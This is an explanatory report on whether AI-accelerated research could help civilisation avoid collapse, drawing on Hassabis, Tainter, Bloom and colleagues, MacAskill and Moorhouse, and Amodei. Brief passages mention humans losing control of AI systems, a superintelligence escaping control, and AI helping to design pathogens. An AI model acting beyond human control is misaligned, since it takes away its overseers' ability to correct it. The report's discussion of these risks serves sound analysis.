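# Could faster problem solving by AI help civilisation survive the risk of collapse?

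## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Humanity faces several dangers it has not learned to control, including climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Some scientists and technology executives argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could find solutions to these dangers before one of them causes civilisation to collapse. Critics reply that AI creates dangers of its own, and that solutions don't help unless people carry them out.

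Demis Hassabis has made the hopeful case plainly. He co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In an April 2025 interview with Time magazine (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*), he said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. He said AI was almost like the cavalry. He did not expect countries to act together on climate "quick enough" to matter, and he saw no way out except more technology, including new kinds of energy that AI would help to develop.

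He attached a condition, "if we build AI correctly", which he said could fail in two ways: bad actors could use the technology for harm, or people could lose control of the systems. A year later he held the same view, saying in a talk at Stanford that he would be "much more worried" about climate, energy and disease in a world without AI on the way (transcript in McDowell, 2026). By October 2026 he had become Google DeepMind's chair, and according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) he was calling for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities.

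Hassabis wants technology to address climate change where diplomacy has failed. But he also holds that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) he cited climate as evidence of how hard such agreement is. By his own account, then, AI offers a way around countries' failure to cooperate on climate only if they manage to cooperate on AI.

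### Collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

Collapse means a rapid, lasting loss of a society's organisation, population or productive capacity, from which recovery may be possible. For example, around the ninth century the Maya abandoned most of their great cities in the southern lowlands, and the political order that had run them did not come back, but millions of their descendants are alive today.

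Extinction is the death of every human being, which a large enough asteroid impact could cause. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if billions of people lived under it. A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if civilisation can never recover.

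These distinctions matter because protection against one outcome may do nothing to prevent another, or may make it more likely. Deflecting an asteroid does not help a state whose harvests have failed. Mass surveillance by AI might catch someone preparing to release a deadly virus, but it might also make a dictatorship permanent. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI from a popular interview podcast, lists seven speakers who feared that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control.

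The type of problem also matters. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, set out three tests for whether a problem suits present AI techniques. It should have too many possible answers to check one by one, enough data or a good enough simulator for a system to learn which answers are plausible, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein structure passes all three. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, structural biologists had measured about 150,000 structures over several decades, and a system could look for the shape with the lowest energy. Parts of vaccine design look similar. Preventing a war between two nuclear powers is different, because there is no large set of past nuclear wars to learn from and the two governments would not agree on what to maximise.

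### How to add up danger over time

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time or, for a shorter question, over a stated period. The probability of survival follows from it:

survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Take a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a number chosen purely for illustration. Over 100 years the cumulative risk is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, which leaves roughly a 90% chance of survival. Over 1,000 years the cumulative risk reaches 1, and the chance falls to about 37%. A hazard rate that never drops adds up without limit, however small it is, so the chance of surviving indefinitely goes to zero. Long-term survival requires the hazard to fall, and to fall fast enough that the total stays finite.

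The formula applies to existential catastrophe without adjustment, because such an event can happen only once. A society can collapse, recover and collapse again, so for collapse the formula gives the chance of getting through the period without any collapse.

Hazards from separate causes also add together, so AI helps civilisation survive only if it lowers the total, including any danger from AI itself. Evidence that it reduces the danger from pandemics, for example, is not enough on its own.

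### The argument in five steps

Hassabis's remark packs several claims into a sentence or two. Spelled out, they are:

1. The problems are outrunning our present ability to solve them.
2. AI finds solutions much faster.
3. People put the solutions into practice in time.
4. The same speed does not add more danger than it removes.
5. AI still works when a crisis comes.

The conclusion holds for a particular danger only if all five steps hold for that danger. For a lethal new virus, step 1 fails if a working vaccine already exists and governments have simply not bought it, because a faster search for vaccines would not help. Step 2 fails if AI cannot find a vaccine any sooner than laboratories can without it. Step 3 fails if AI designs a vaccine in a day but trials and manufacturing take two years and the virus does its damage in one. Step 4 fails if the same AI system helped somebody make the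 virus. Step 5 fails if so many power workers fall ill that the data centres shut down before the design is finished. Any one of these failures would defeat the claim that AI will rescue us from the virus, though AI might still help a little.

The first step is ambiguous. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon uses the term "ingenuity gap" for the shortfall between the solutions a society needs and those it can supply, but a society can fall short either because nobody knows the answer or because people know it and will not act on it together. Hassabis's complaint about climate is mostly about the failure to act together. AI helps with that only if it produces something that makes agreement unnecessary, such as clean energy so cheap that countries adopt it out of self-interest.

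Hassabis, who builds AI tools, told Manyika that he expects them to make scientists perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient over the next decade or so. His forecast covers the scientist's own work, not the whole path from idea to remedy. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports on an October 2026 speech in which he said that AI may help to propose a hypothesis, but somebody must still gather data and run the experiment. He also told Perrigo that the infrastructure for mining asteroids, part of his picture of future abundance, would take decades to build. A very large gain in step 2 may therefore produce only a small gain in step 3.

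Hassabis sounds least sure about step 4. According to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), he told his audience that models able to help cure diseases could also help to design pathogens, and that humanity has "little margin for error" over the coming decade. In McDowell's transcript, he describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which one that spends longer on safety loses ground to one that does not, so companies may not take enough care. Faster problem solving might shorten humanity's exposure to dangers that last as long as it stays at its present level of technology (state risk), but it might also add dangers that come from introducing the new technology (transition risk).

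AI can lower or raise the total risk. Suppose, again for illustration only, that a century carries a cumulative risk of 0.10 without AI, and that AI removes 0.06 of it but adds 0.08 of its own. The total rises to 0.12, and the chance of survival falls from about 90% to about 89%, even though AI removes more than half of the original risk.

Step 5 does not always matter, because some protections, such as a stored vaccine or a finished sea wall, don't need a working computer. It matters when people expect to use AI during the emergency, or when they have come to depend on it for ordinary things like running a power grid.

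Even if each of the five steps looks likely, all five together may not be. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time. The 80% is just an illustration, and the real chances will differ from one danger to the next. It would also be a mistake to treat the steps as independent, because an AI system good enough at engineering to satisfy step 2 might well make step 3 easier.

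### Who holds the argument, and who doubts it

Truong and colleagues compiled the most systematic record of who says what in a study posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. It covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's views on AI into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and its premises, and a third model merged the results. Where a guest left a premise unsaid, the models supplied it, on the assumption that the guest was trying to be coherent. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains, found no invented content and had no reservations about 196.

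On existential risk, the study lists 38 causal stories that support optimism and 32 that support pessimism. One of the optimistic stories is almost the same as the argument discussed here. In this story, humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could identify and neutralise them. AI can also augment human intelligence to deal with problems that are now beyond it. The conclusion is that AI is more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. Five speakers made this argument, in six chains.

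In that form, the argument covers steps 1 and 2 and then jumps to the conclusion. It skips step 4, offering no reason to think that AI's own dangers are smaller than the ones it removes. Both sides also omit step 3, since none of the 70 stories depends on whether factories, power lines or governments would deliver AI's solutions in time. This may be because the catalogue concerns dangers from AI and not the politics of deployment, but the public case for rescue still lacks an important step.

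Several other entries bear on the five steps, though Truong and colleagues did not sort them this way:

| Claim in the catalogue | Side | Chains | Speakers | Step it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Improving one part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere | Optimistic | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Technology outpaces human control | Pessimistic | 11 | 10 | 4 |
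| AI gives malevolent people the means of catastrophe | Pessimistic | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| AI cannot sustain itself without human infrastructure | Optimistic | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Dependence on AI erodes the knowledge that maintains civilisation | Pessimistic | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The "optimistic" label is misleading here because it means optimistic about danger from AI, and several of these claims are bad news for anybody hoping for rescue by AI. If superintelligence is not close, it can neither destroy nor save humanity soon. The speaker who argued that AI depends on human infrastructure meant to reassure people that some of them would survive a collapse while the machines would stop. But if the machines would stop in a collapse, that is a problem for step 5.

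One way to avoid the tension is to rely on narrow tools, which do one job well and have no wider powers. Only one speaker in the catalogue argued for this, though Hassabis leans towards it. In McDowell's transcript, he wishes that researchers had built general AI slowly in a shared facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later than now seems likely, while specialised systems like AlphaFold delivered cures. Someone could accept all five steps for such tools but reject step 4 for a general system.

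The counts record how often guests of one host made an argument between April 2018 and March 2026, and a remark from 2018 counts the same as one from this year. They don't measure whether an argument is sound. The study is more useful for showing where the two sides disagree. Truong and colleagues compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting chains on existential risk and traced each conflict to its roots, the disagreements that do not depend on earlier ones. About two-thirds of the roots were disputes over causes or forecasts, and about 11% were disputes over what is good or bad. The second figure could be too low if people leave their values unsaid. The researchers reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that a separate project, in which opposing experts worked through their differences for months, reached the same result.

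The study's leading example is a disagreement between two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun considers the catastrophic risks of AI overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks people cannot keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. They also differ on whether the long history of countermeasures against new technologies is a useful guide, as LeCun thinks it is. The study contrasts this with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

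## Is problem solving falling behind the problems?

The argument that AI could rescue civilisation starts from the claim that humanity's problems are growing faster than its ability to solve them. Homer-Dixon developed that idea in a 1995 article, *The Ingenuity Gap*, and in his 2000 book of the same name. He uses "ingenuity" to mean ideas, new or old, that people apply to practical problems. Technical ingenuity produces technology such as a drought-resistant crop, while social ingenuity produces the laws, markets and institutions needed to fund the crop's development and get the seed to farmers. A society often needs the social ingenuity first, because without working institutions nobody develops the technology or puts it to use.

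The article opens with the economists' optimistic case that over two centuries total wealth has grown and most important resources have become less scarce in economic terms. Homer-Dixon then asks what produced that wealth, and whether the same things will let people overcome scarcity in future. He worries that the need for ingenuity can grow faster than the supply.

Societies need more problem solving as they become larger, faster and more closely connected, because their problems get harder. A village that loses its harvest needs grain from the next valley, but a city of ten million that loses its electricity needs people who can restart power stations, keep water flowing and run hospitals on generators, all at once and within a few days.

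The supply of ingenuity can lag behind the need for several reasons. Research takes years, and some questions can't be answered just by spending more. Institutions change slowly. Scarcity can also raise the need for social ingenuity while reducing its supply, because groups that fear losing out fight over what is left and block reforms that would help everyone.

Markets supply some kinds of ingenuity much better than others. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and Simon won. But according to Resources' *The Limits to Ingenuity*, the metals were all private goods, so anyone who found more copper or a substitute for it stood to profit. Companies have less incentive to protect people against pandemics, since they can't bill everyone who stayed healthy because a monitoring network caught an outbreak early.

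The weakness of Homer-Dixon's idea is that ingenuity has no unit of measurement. If people infer a shortfall of ingenuity only from a society's failure, no evidence could count against the theory.

### Tainter's theory of collapse

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter has a theory of collapse based on costs, which historians can sometimes measure. He set it out in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) and restated it in later papers. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), he defines collapse as a society quickly becoming much simpler, politically, economically or socially, than it had long been. His definition is narrower than this report's, since it excludes deaths and lost production unless organisation is also lost. In his sense, a society is more complex when it has more specialised parts and more organisation holding them together.

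The theory starts from the observation that new problems keep arising. People usually respond by adding something, such as a technology, an office, specialists or rules. They do so because it works, and Tainter thinks it leaves people better off on balance. But each addition takes energy, labour, money or time, which people have to keep supplying. Before fossil fuels, a more complex society generally meant that people worked harder.

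People also try the cheap and effective remedies first, so later ones cost more and achieve less, which economists call diminishing marginal returns. Between 1850 and 1910, for example, American dairy farmers raised the yield of each cow by 50% through winter milking, better feed and cleaner barns. Each step was sensible at the time, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%.

Eventually, adding more complexity to a society uses more resources than it brings in. The society then has little in reserve for the next emergency, so a war or a run of bad harvests that it would once have survived can reduce it to a simpler form. Tainter (1996), in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, argues that problem-solving systems either get growing subsidies of energy or collapse.

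### Rome and the cost of staying the same

Tainter's most detailed example is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest was profitable at first, because the Romans seized wealth that other peoples had built up over generations. Afterwards they had to govern and defend each province for centuries, and they paid for this out of yearly harvests. Taxes barely covered ordinary administration, so a war could leave the treasury short.

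In 64 AD the emperor Nero faced the costs of war on the eastern frontier and of rebuilding Rome after the Great Fire. He cut the silver in the denarius, the main silver coin, from 98% to 93%. Later emperors did the same, and two centuries later the coinage was worthless and the government insolvent. Between 235 and 284 the empire had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers, and in the 260s it shrank to Italy, the Balkans and North Africa.

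The emperors Diocletian and Constantine rescued the Roman Empire by making its government larger and more organised. They doubled the army. To support it, they raised taxes, conscripted labour and told people what occupations to follow, and officials could hold one village liable for another's taxes. At one point the government would not accept its own coins as payment.

Under those taxes the population could not recover from earlier plagues. Farmers gave up the poorer land, and many fled to the protection of rich landowners. By 400 about 20 senatorial families owned most of Gaul and Italy. The government came to rely almost entirely on Germanic troops, and in 476, when it could no longer pay them, they overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

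The remedy of Diocletian and Constantine worked for a time, since the western empire lasted nearly two more centuries. But the extra spending won no new territory or wealth. It only maintained what the empire already had, and eventually the empire could no longer afford it.

A reviewer of Tainter's 1988 book, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, found it weird that a society should collapse just because it can't add another layer of complexity. Tainter's own work describes a society that survived by simplifying. By the middle of the seventh century, the Eastern Roman (Byzantine) Empire had lost its richest provinces to Arab armies and could pay its soldiers less than a quarter of what they had once earned. It gave them land in return for hereditary military service, so they fed themselves and the government needed fewer officials to collect and spend taxes. Cities shrank to fortified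 hilltops and education was reduced to basic literacy, but the army fought better, and after 840 the empire nearly doubled in size. Falling returns on complexity therefore don't make collapse inevitable, though avoiding it may mean giving up much of what people value.

### Shortage of solutions, or shortage of fairness?

Other scholars explain collapse mainly by politics. Luke Kemp, in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), argues that large states have mostly rested on domination, with a small elite extracting wealth from everyone else. In his account, growing inequality weakens a society as elites fight each other for position, corruption spreads, ordinary people grow poorer and less healthy, and a narrow ruling group makes bad decisions. A drought, an invasion or an epidemic then brings down the weakened state. Kemp also argues that many ordinary people lived better after their rulers fell. Peter Turchin,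 who studies political instability with historical data, similarly blames falling living standards combined with too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions.

The Roman evidence fits Kemp's explanation about as well as Tainter's. The state went bankrupt while 20 families owned most of two of its main regions, so the wealth existed, but the state was failing to collect from the people who had it. Tainter can reply that the state would have needed less revenue if its army and administration had cost less, and one empire's history can't settle which of them is right.

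This disagreement affects whether AI would help. If Tainter is right, problem solving that works better and takes fewer resources directly addresses the cause of collapse. If Kemp is right, an elite could use better problem solving to extract more and stay in power longer, which would make the society more fragile. Homer-Dixon's framework covers both possibilities, because a failure to tax the rich is a shortage of social ingenuity. But a clever plan may not cure that shortage, since those who gain from the present arrangement will often understand the plan and still oppose it.

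### Are the returns to research falling?

Tainter believes that modern science, like Roman government, is producing diminishing returns. His best-known example is medicine. He divided American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care, and found that the ratio fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. He says this happened because doctors conquered the cheapest diseases first; the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000. But the ratio is a harsh test, because if a country doubles the share of income it spends on health, its people have to live twice as long to keep the ratio steady.

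Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter used US patent records to test the common assumption that innovation will remain as productive as it has been in the recent past. In *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (2010), they concluded that this optimism may be unwarranted. Tainter has since described the pattern in a talk at Utah State University. According to Gilbert, in *The End of Invention?*, Tainter and his colleagues examined three million patents. In the mid-1970s, individuals or small groups commonly applied for patents, but since then research teams have grown dramatically and the number of patents per inventor has dropped steeply. Counting patents treats a trivial patent and a great invention as equal, so it can't show whether the larger teams produced better work.

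Economists have a more direct measure. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is constant if a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a steady percentage rate. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests this for the whole United States. It measures growth by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and machinery don't explain. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. The spending includes items such as films and music, but most of it is research and development.

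In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold after the 1930s while growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or a little over 5% a year, which halves it every 13 years. They repeated the exercise for transistor density on chips, crop yields, and lives saved from cancer and heart disease, where they could measure progress more directly.

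| Area of research | Period | Average yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| New types of drug | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease, effort measured by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| All cancers, effort measured by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 |
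| All cancers, effort measured by publications | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 |
| Cotton yields, on one of two measures of effort | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | rising |

The direction is much the same almost everywhere, but the speed depends heavily on how one counts the effort, as the two rows for cancer show. Chips are a surprising case because their density kept doubling about every two years throughout. To maintain that pace, manufacturers used more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

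None of this shows that humanity is falling behind its problems. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a constant percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Growing by 2% a year indefinitely takes a bigger improvement each year, whereas a society facing one particular virus needs only one vaccine. Falling research productivity threatens survival only where the danger also keeps growing, or where the missing solution is one of those that take the most research to find.

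Some economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, although many other things affect growth. Fort and colleagues linked US patents to census records of every American private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021, and studied separately how research spending leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed firms, which earlier studies had often relied on, but even these firms came to produce more patents per dollar that other firms went on to cite, and more that the researchers classed as breakthroughs.

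Fort and colleagues also found that a 1% increase in a given firm's research budget was associated with about 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and about 0.48% more by the 2010s. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also saw sales per worker grow faster, and that link did not weaken over the decades. But the growth left over after accounting for patents and employment did weaken, especially after 2002.

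Their finding need not contradict Tainter's count of patents per inventor, because the number of names on a patent doesn't show how much time or money each person put into it. Patents cover only some ideas, as the researchers point out, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be unpatented. Even so, the evidence is more detailed than any earlier evidence, and it weakens the claim that discovery itself is the bottleneck.

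Rivalry between firms is one possible explanation for the slower growth. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Ando and colleagues (2026), who estimate that the returns to research in American manufacturing firms have risen since the late 1970s, but that competitors' inventions make a firm's own knowledge obsolete sooner, so less of it accumulates. If so, much of the research that firms do cancels out their rivals' research.

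Aghion and colleagues examined whether new fields of research open as old ones are exhausted. They used a text-analysis program to sort more than 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic rose, peaked and declined, much as Tainter would expect, but new combinations of topics kept replacing the old ones and the total number of articles kept growing. The number of articles is a poor measure of problems solved, though, and in the journals they studied, the number of authors grew by 4.7% a year while the number of papers grew by 3.2%. They attribute the difference to authors spreading their work over more journals. The study suggests that a permanent shortage of new questions is unlikely, at least in economics, but it doesn't show that the answers are useful.

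### What a tenfold gain would buy

Suppose nevertheless that Bloom and colleagues are right, and that AI multiplies research capacity by ten, once. Tenfold is the lower end of Hassabis's forecast for individual scientists, and it serves here only as an illustration. If research productivity halves every 13 years, the number of years before a tenfold gain is used up is

13 × log₂(10) ≈ 13 × 3.32 ≈ 43 years

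A tenfold increase in research effort would be cancelled out after 43 years, when each unit of research achieves a tenth of what it used to. A hundredfold increase would last about 86 years. The calculation assumes that human research effort stays level. That effort has grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s, but the growth may not last. *Ultimate Resource Peaking*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, gives evidence that the world is producing fewer potential innovators.

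The calculation also assumes that people bring in the extra capacity gradually, just fast enough to keep growth steady, but they might use it all at once. In the model that Bloom and colleagues favour, research gets harder as people find more ideas, rather than as time passes, so a tenfold effort would make it get harder much faster. Using their figures for the US economy, growth would jump to ten times its old rate and then fall back to that rate in about 17 years. Total factor productivity would roughly double in either case, but doing so in 17 years instead of 43 could greatly benefit a society facing a dangerous century.

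A gain that keeps compounding can sustain faster growth. If research capacity doubles every 13 years, it exactly offsets the decline and growth stays constant. If it doubles every five years, a rate chosen for illustration, growth in the same model settles at 13/5, or 2.6, times its old rate and stays there as long as the doubling continues. Long-run growth therefore depends on whether AI's capacity keeps growing and how much of that growth turns into research.

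### AI on Tainter's curve

Tainter told an audience at Utah State that, "barring unforeseen developments", innovation is heading towards becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable". But his own account of history includes an unforeseen development of that kind.

From the fifteenth century, European states fought one another almost continuously, and each soon matched its rivals' new weapons. Several armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and the cost of fielding one soldier rose by 500% in the decades before 1630, yet land wars still mostly ended in stalemate. These states avoided spending themselves into collapse, as Rome had, by finding new resources, first overseas and later in coal, oil and nuclear fuel. Tainter credits both their inventiveness and their luck, because the resources were there to find.

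Optimists can argue that AI could do what coal once did. If AI does the work of many specialists at a small fraction of the cost, each further layer of complexity becomes cheaper to add and run, and the point where costs exceed benefits comes later. AI may also provide reserve problem-solving capacity, which Tainter (2014), in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience*, says a resilient society must have. A country can move computers from one task to another in an afternoon, far faster than it could retrain its accountants as virologists. The comparison with coal is limited because coal supplied energy, whereas AI consumes it and would add to the supply only indirectly, by helping people find or build cheaper sources.

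Richard Heinberg, a writer on energy who died in July 2026, saw AI as another expensive layer of complexity. He had already drawn on Tainter's book in *Won't innovation, substitution, and efficiency keep us growing?*, which considers whether technology can keep economies growing. He later objected that AI would speed up everything an industrial economy does, including the mining, burning and clearing that made it unsustainable. He thought a society that solved each shortage faster would also reach the next one faster, with more people and machines to supply.

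Heinberg's objection is strongest where AI makes a harmful activity cheaper, for example by finding oil that nobody could previously afford to look for. It is weaker where a solution permanently removes a cost. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries stopped vaccinating the public against it, and a task that had occupied health workers all over the world largely disappeared. Tainter's theory hardly covers solutions like that, which leave a society with less to maintain. Computer security is closer to his pattern, because if attackers and defenders both use AI, the defenders have to keep paying for better systems to stay as safe as they were.

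## How much faster do machines find solutions?

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, forecast that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show how fast that would be, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. Astronauts would walk on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

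They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much working remotely. Two trends increase it. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and more efficient models let the same computing power run about ten times as many copies each year without any loss of ability. They base the second figure partly on the cost of running a model as good as one from late 2022, which fell about 500-fold in under three years. Together, the two trends multiply AI research effort by 25 (2.5 × 10) each year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so they say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster.

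Growth at that rate soon matters a great deal, even if AI starts with a tiny share of the world's research. If AI now contributed 1% as much as human researchers, for example, it would contribute 25% as much in a year and more than six times as much as they do in two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades and perhaps within one. By then, AI systems together could do almost all the thinking that research requires.

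### From more research to more progress

Ten times as much research brings less than ten times as much progress, because research has diminishing returns and because more people working at the same time will duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. They find that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time, or nearly double every year.

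Even their slow scenario, in which companies can no longer carry out larger training runs and AI does not speed up its own development, easily passes that mark. Research effort still grows fivefold a year after AI matches humans, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress. That is over 16,000 times the growth in effort they need for a century of progress, but it produces only about three times as much progress because returns fall steeply in their model.

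The trends behind these numbers could slow down, and some are hard to measure. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate of how fast computing power in the largest training runs is growing, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. They are also inconsistent about their slow scenario, later describing it as a ten billion-fold increase rather than a ten million-fold one. Neither problem matters much to the conclusion, because both figures are far above 600.

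Physical experiments matter much more. Researchers have to build equipment, grow cells and wait for results, and extra thinking can't replace those steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold to allow for it. But they don't base this allowance on any data about experiments, and it assumes that enough thinking can make up for a shortage of them. If it takes five years to see whether a treatment works, adding a million researchers won't shorten the wait to one year.

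They reply that, with so much thinking available, scientists could design every experiment to yield as much information as possible. Scientists could also replace some experiments with simulations or existing data, and later build robots to run the rest. Finally, they argue that progress depends on the average across all fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine supplied none.

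The last reply may be enough for a claim about technology as a whole, but it doesn't show that a society in danger will get the particular solutions it needs. If the danger is a virus, for example, a century of progress in mathematics will not stop it.

### What holds research back when thinking is cheap

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, asked in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what would limit progress if intelligence were abundant. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and ran at 10 to 100 times human speed.

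He compared the situation to that of an air force with too few planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. His list of what could run short when intelligence does not has five entries:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
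- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and government decisions, some of them sensible and some not.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

Amodei still concluded that AI of this kind could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argued that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

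The CRISPR example shows that scientists can overlook a valuable idea for decades. It is weaker evidence about how fast an AI system would have found the idea, because in the 1980s CRISPR was one of many unexplained observations, and most of the others may have led nowhere.

Amodei thinks biology could advance ten times faster but doubts it could advance a hundred times faster, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat some of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about medicine, and list drug development among the fields where slow or expensive experiments would hold back progress.

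### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is a stage that limits the speed of a whole process, however fast the other stages become. In the 1960s the computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out how much a bottleneck costs when a computer splits a job among several processors. The same formula works for research:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If the project originally took one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. The speed-up is the project's original time divided by its new time.

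The table shows the result for three kinds of project. The shares are illustrative, but the speed-ups of 10 and 100 match the range Hassabis forecast for individual scientists.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times faster | 1.7 times faster | 1.7 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 9.2 times faster | 10 times faster |
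| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 50 times faster | 100 times faster |

If thinking takes up 40% of a project's time, it hardly matters whether AI makes scientists think 10 or 100 times faster. Finishing the project much sooner would require speeding up the other 60%.

Drug development looks like the first row, because trials take most of the time. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company spends four years finding a drug and six years testing it in people. If AI finds the drug 100 times faster, the whole project takes just over six years instead of ten. Even that overstates the saving, since finding a drug also involves waiting for cells to grow and for animals to respond.

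Amodei replies that trials need not take so long. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers have to study many patients to be sure that it helps. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller study, and regulators approve it sooner, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. If better drugs cut the trials in the example from six years to one, the whole project would take about a year, nearly ten times faster than before.

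Better predictions could also reduce the number of failed trials. Suppose that one drug candidate in ten works, each trial takes two years, and a company tests its candidates one after another. On average it will need ten trials, or 20 years, to find one that works. If AI can predict results well enough that half the candidates the company tests work, it will need two trials on average, or four years. Each trial still takes two years, but the company finds its drug in a fifth of the time. These numbers are also illustrative, and the gain depends on having animal tests or simulations that predict what happens in people. Amodei hopes AI will help to build them.

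Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes and doesn't limit how many can run at once. A thousand AI systems could develop a thousand drugs side by side, and after six years of trials all the successful ones would be ready at the same time. Amodei's argument relies heavily on such parallel work, which would greatly help a society that faces many slow diseases but do little for one that needs a single drug by next winter.

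### Mathematics

Nearly all of a mathematician's work is thinking, with no need for trials or cell cultures, so AI should speed up mathematics more than almost any other field. The results of 2026 are as dramatic as one would expect.

In September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for nearly 90 years. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down, with its speed growing without limit at some point. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it as a solution, but with some controversy.

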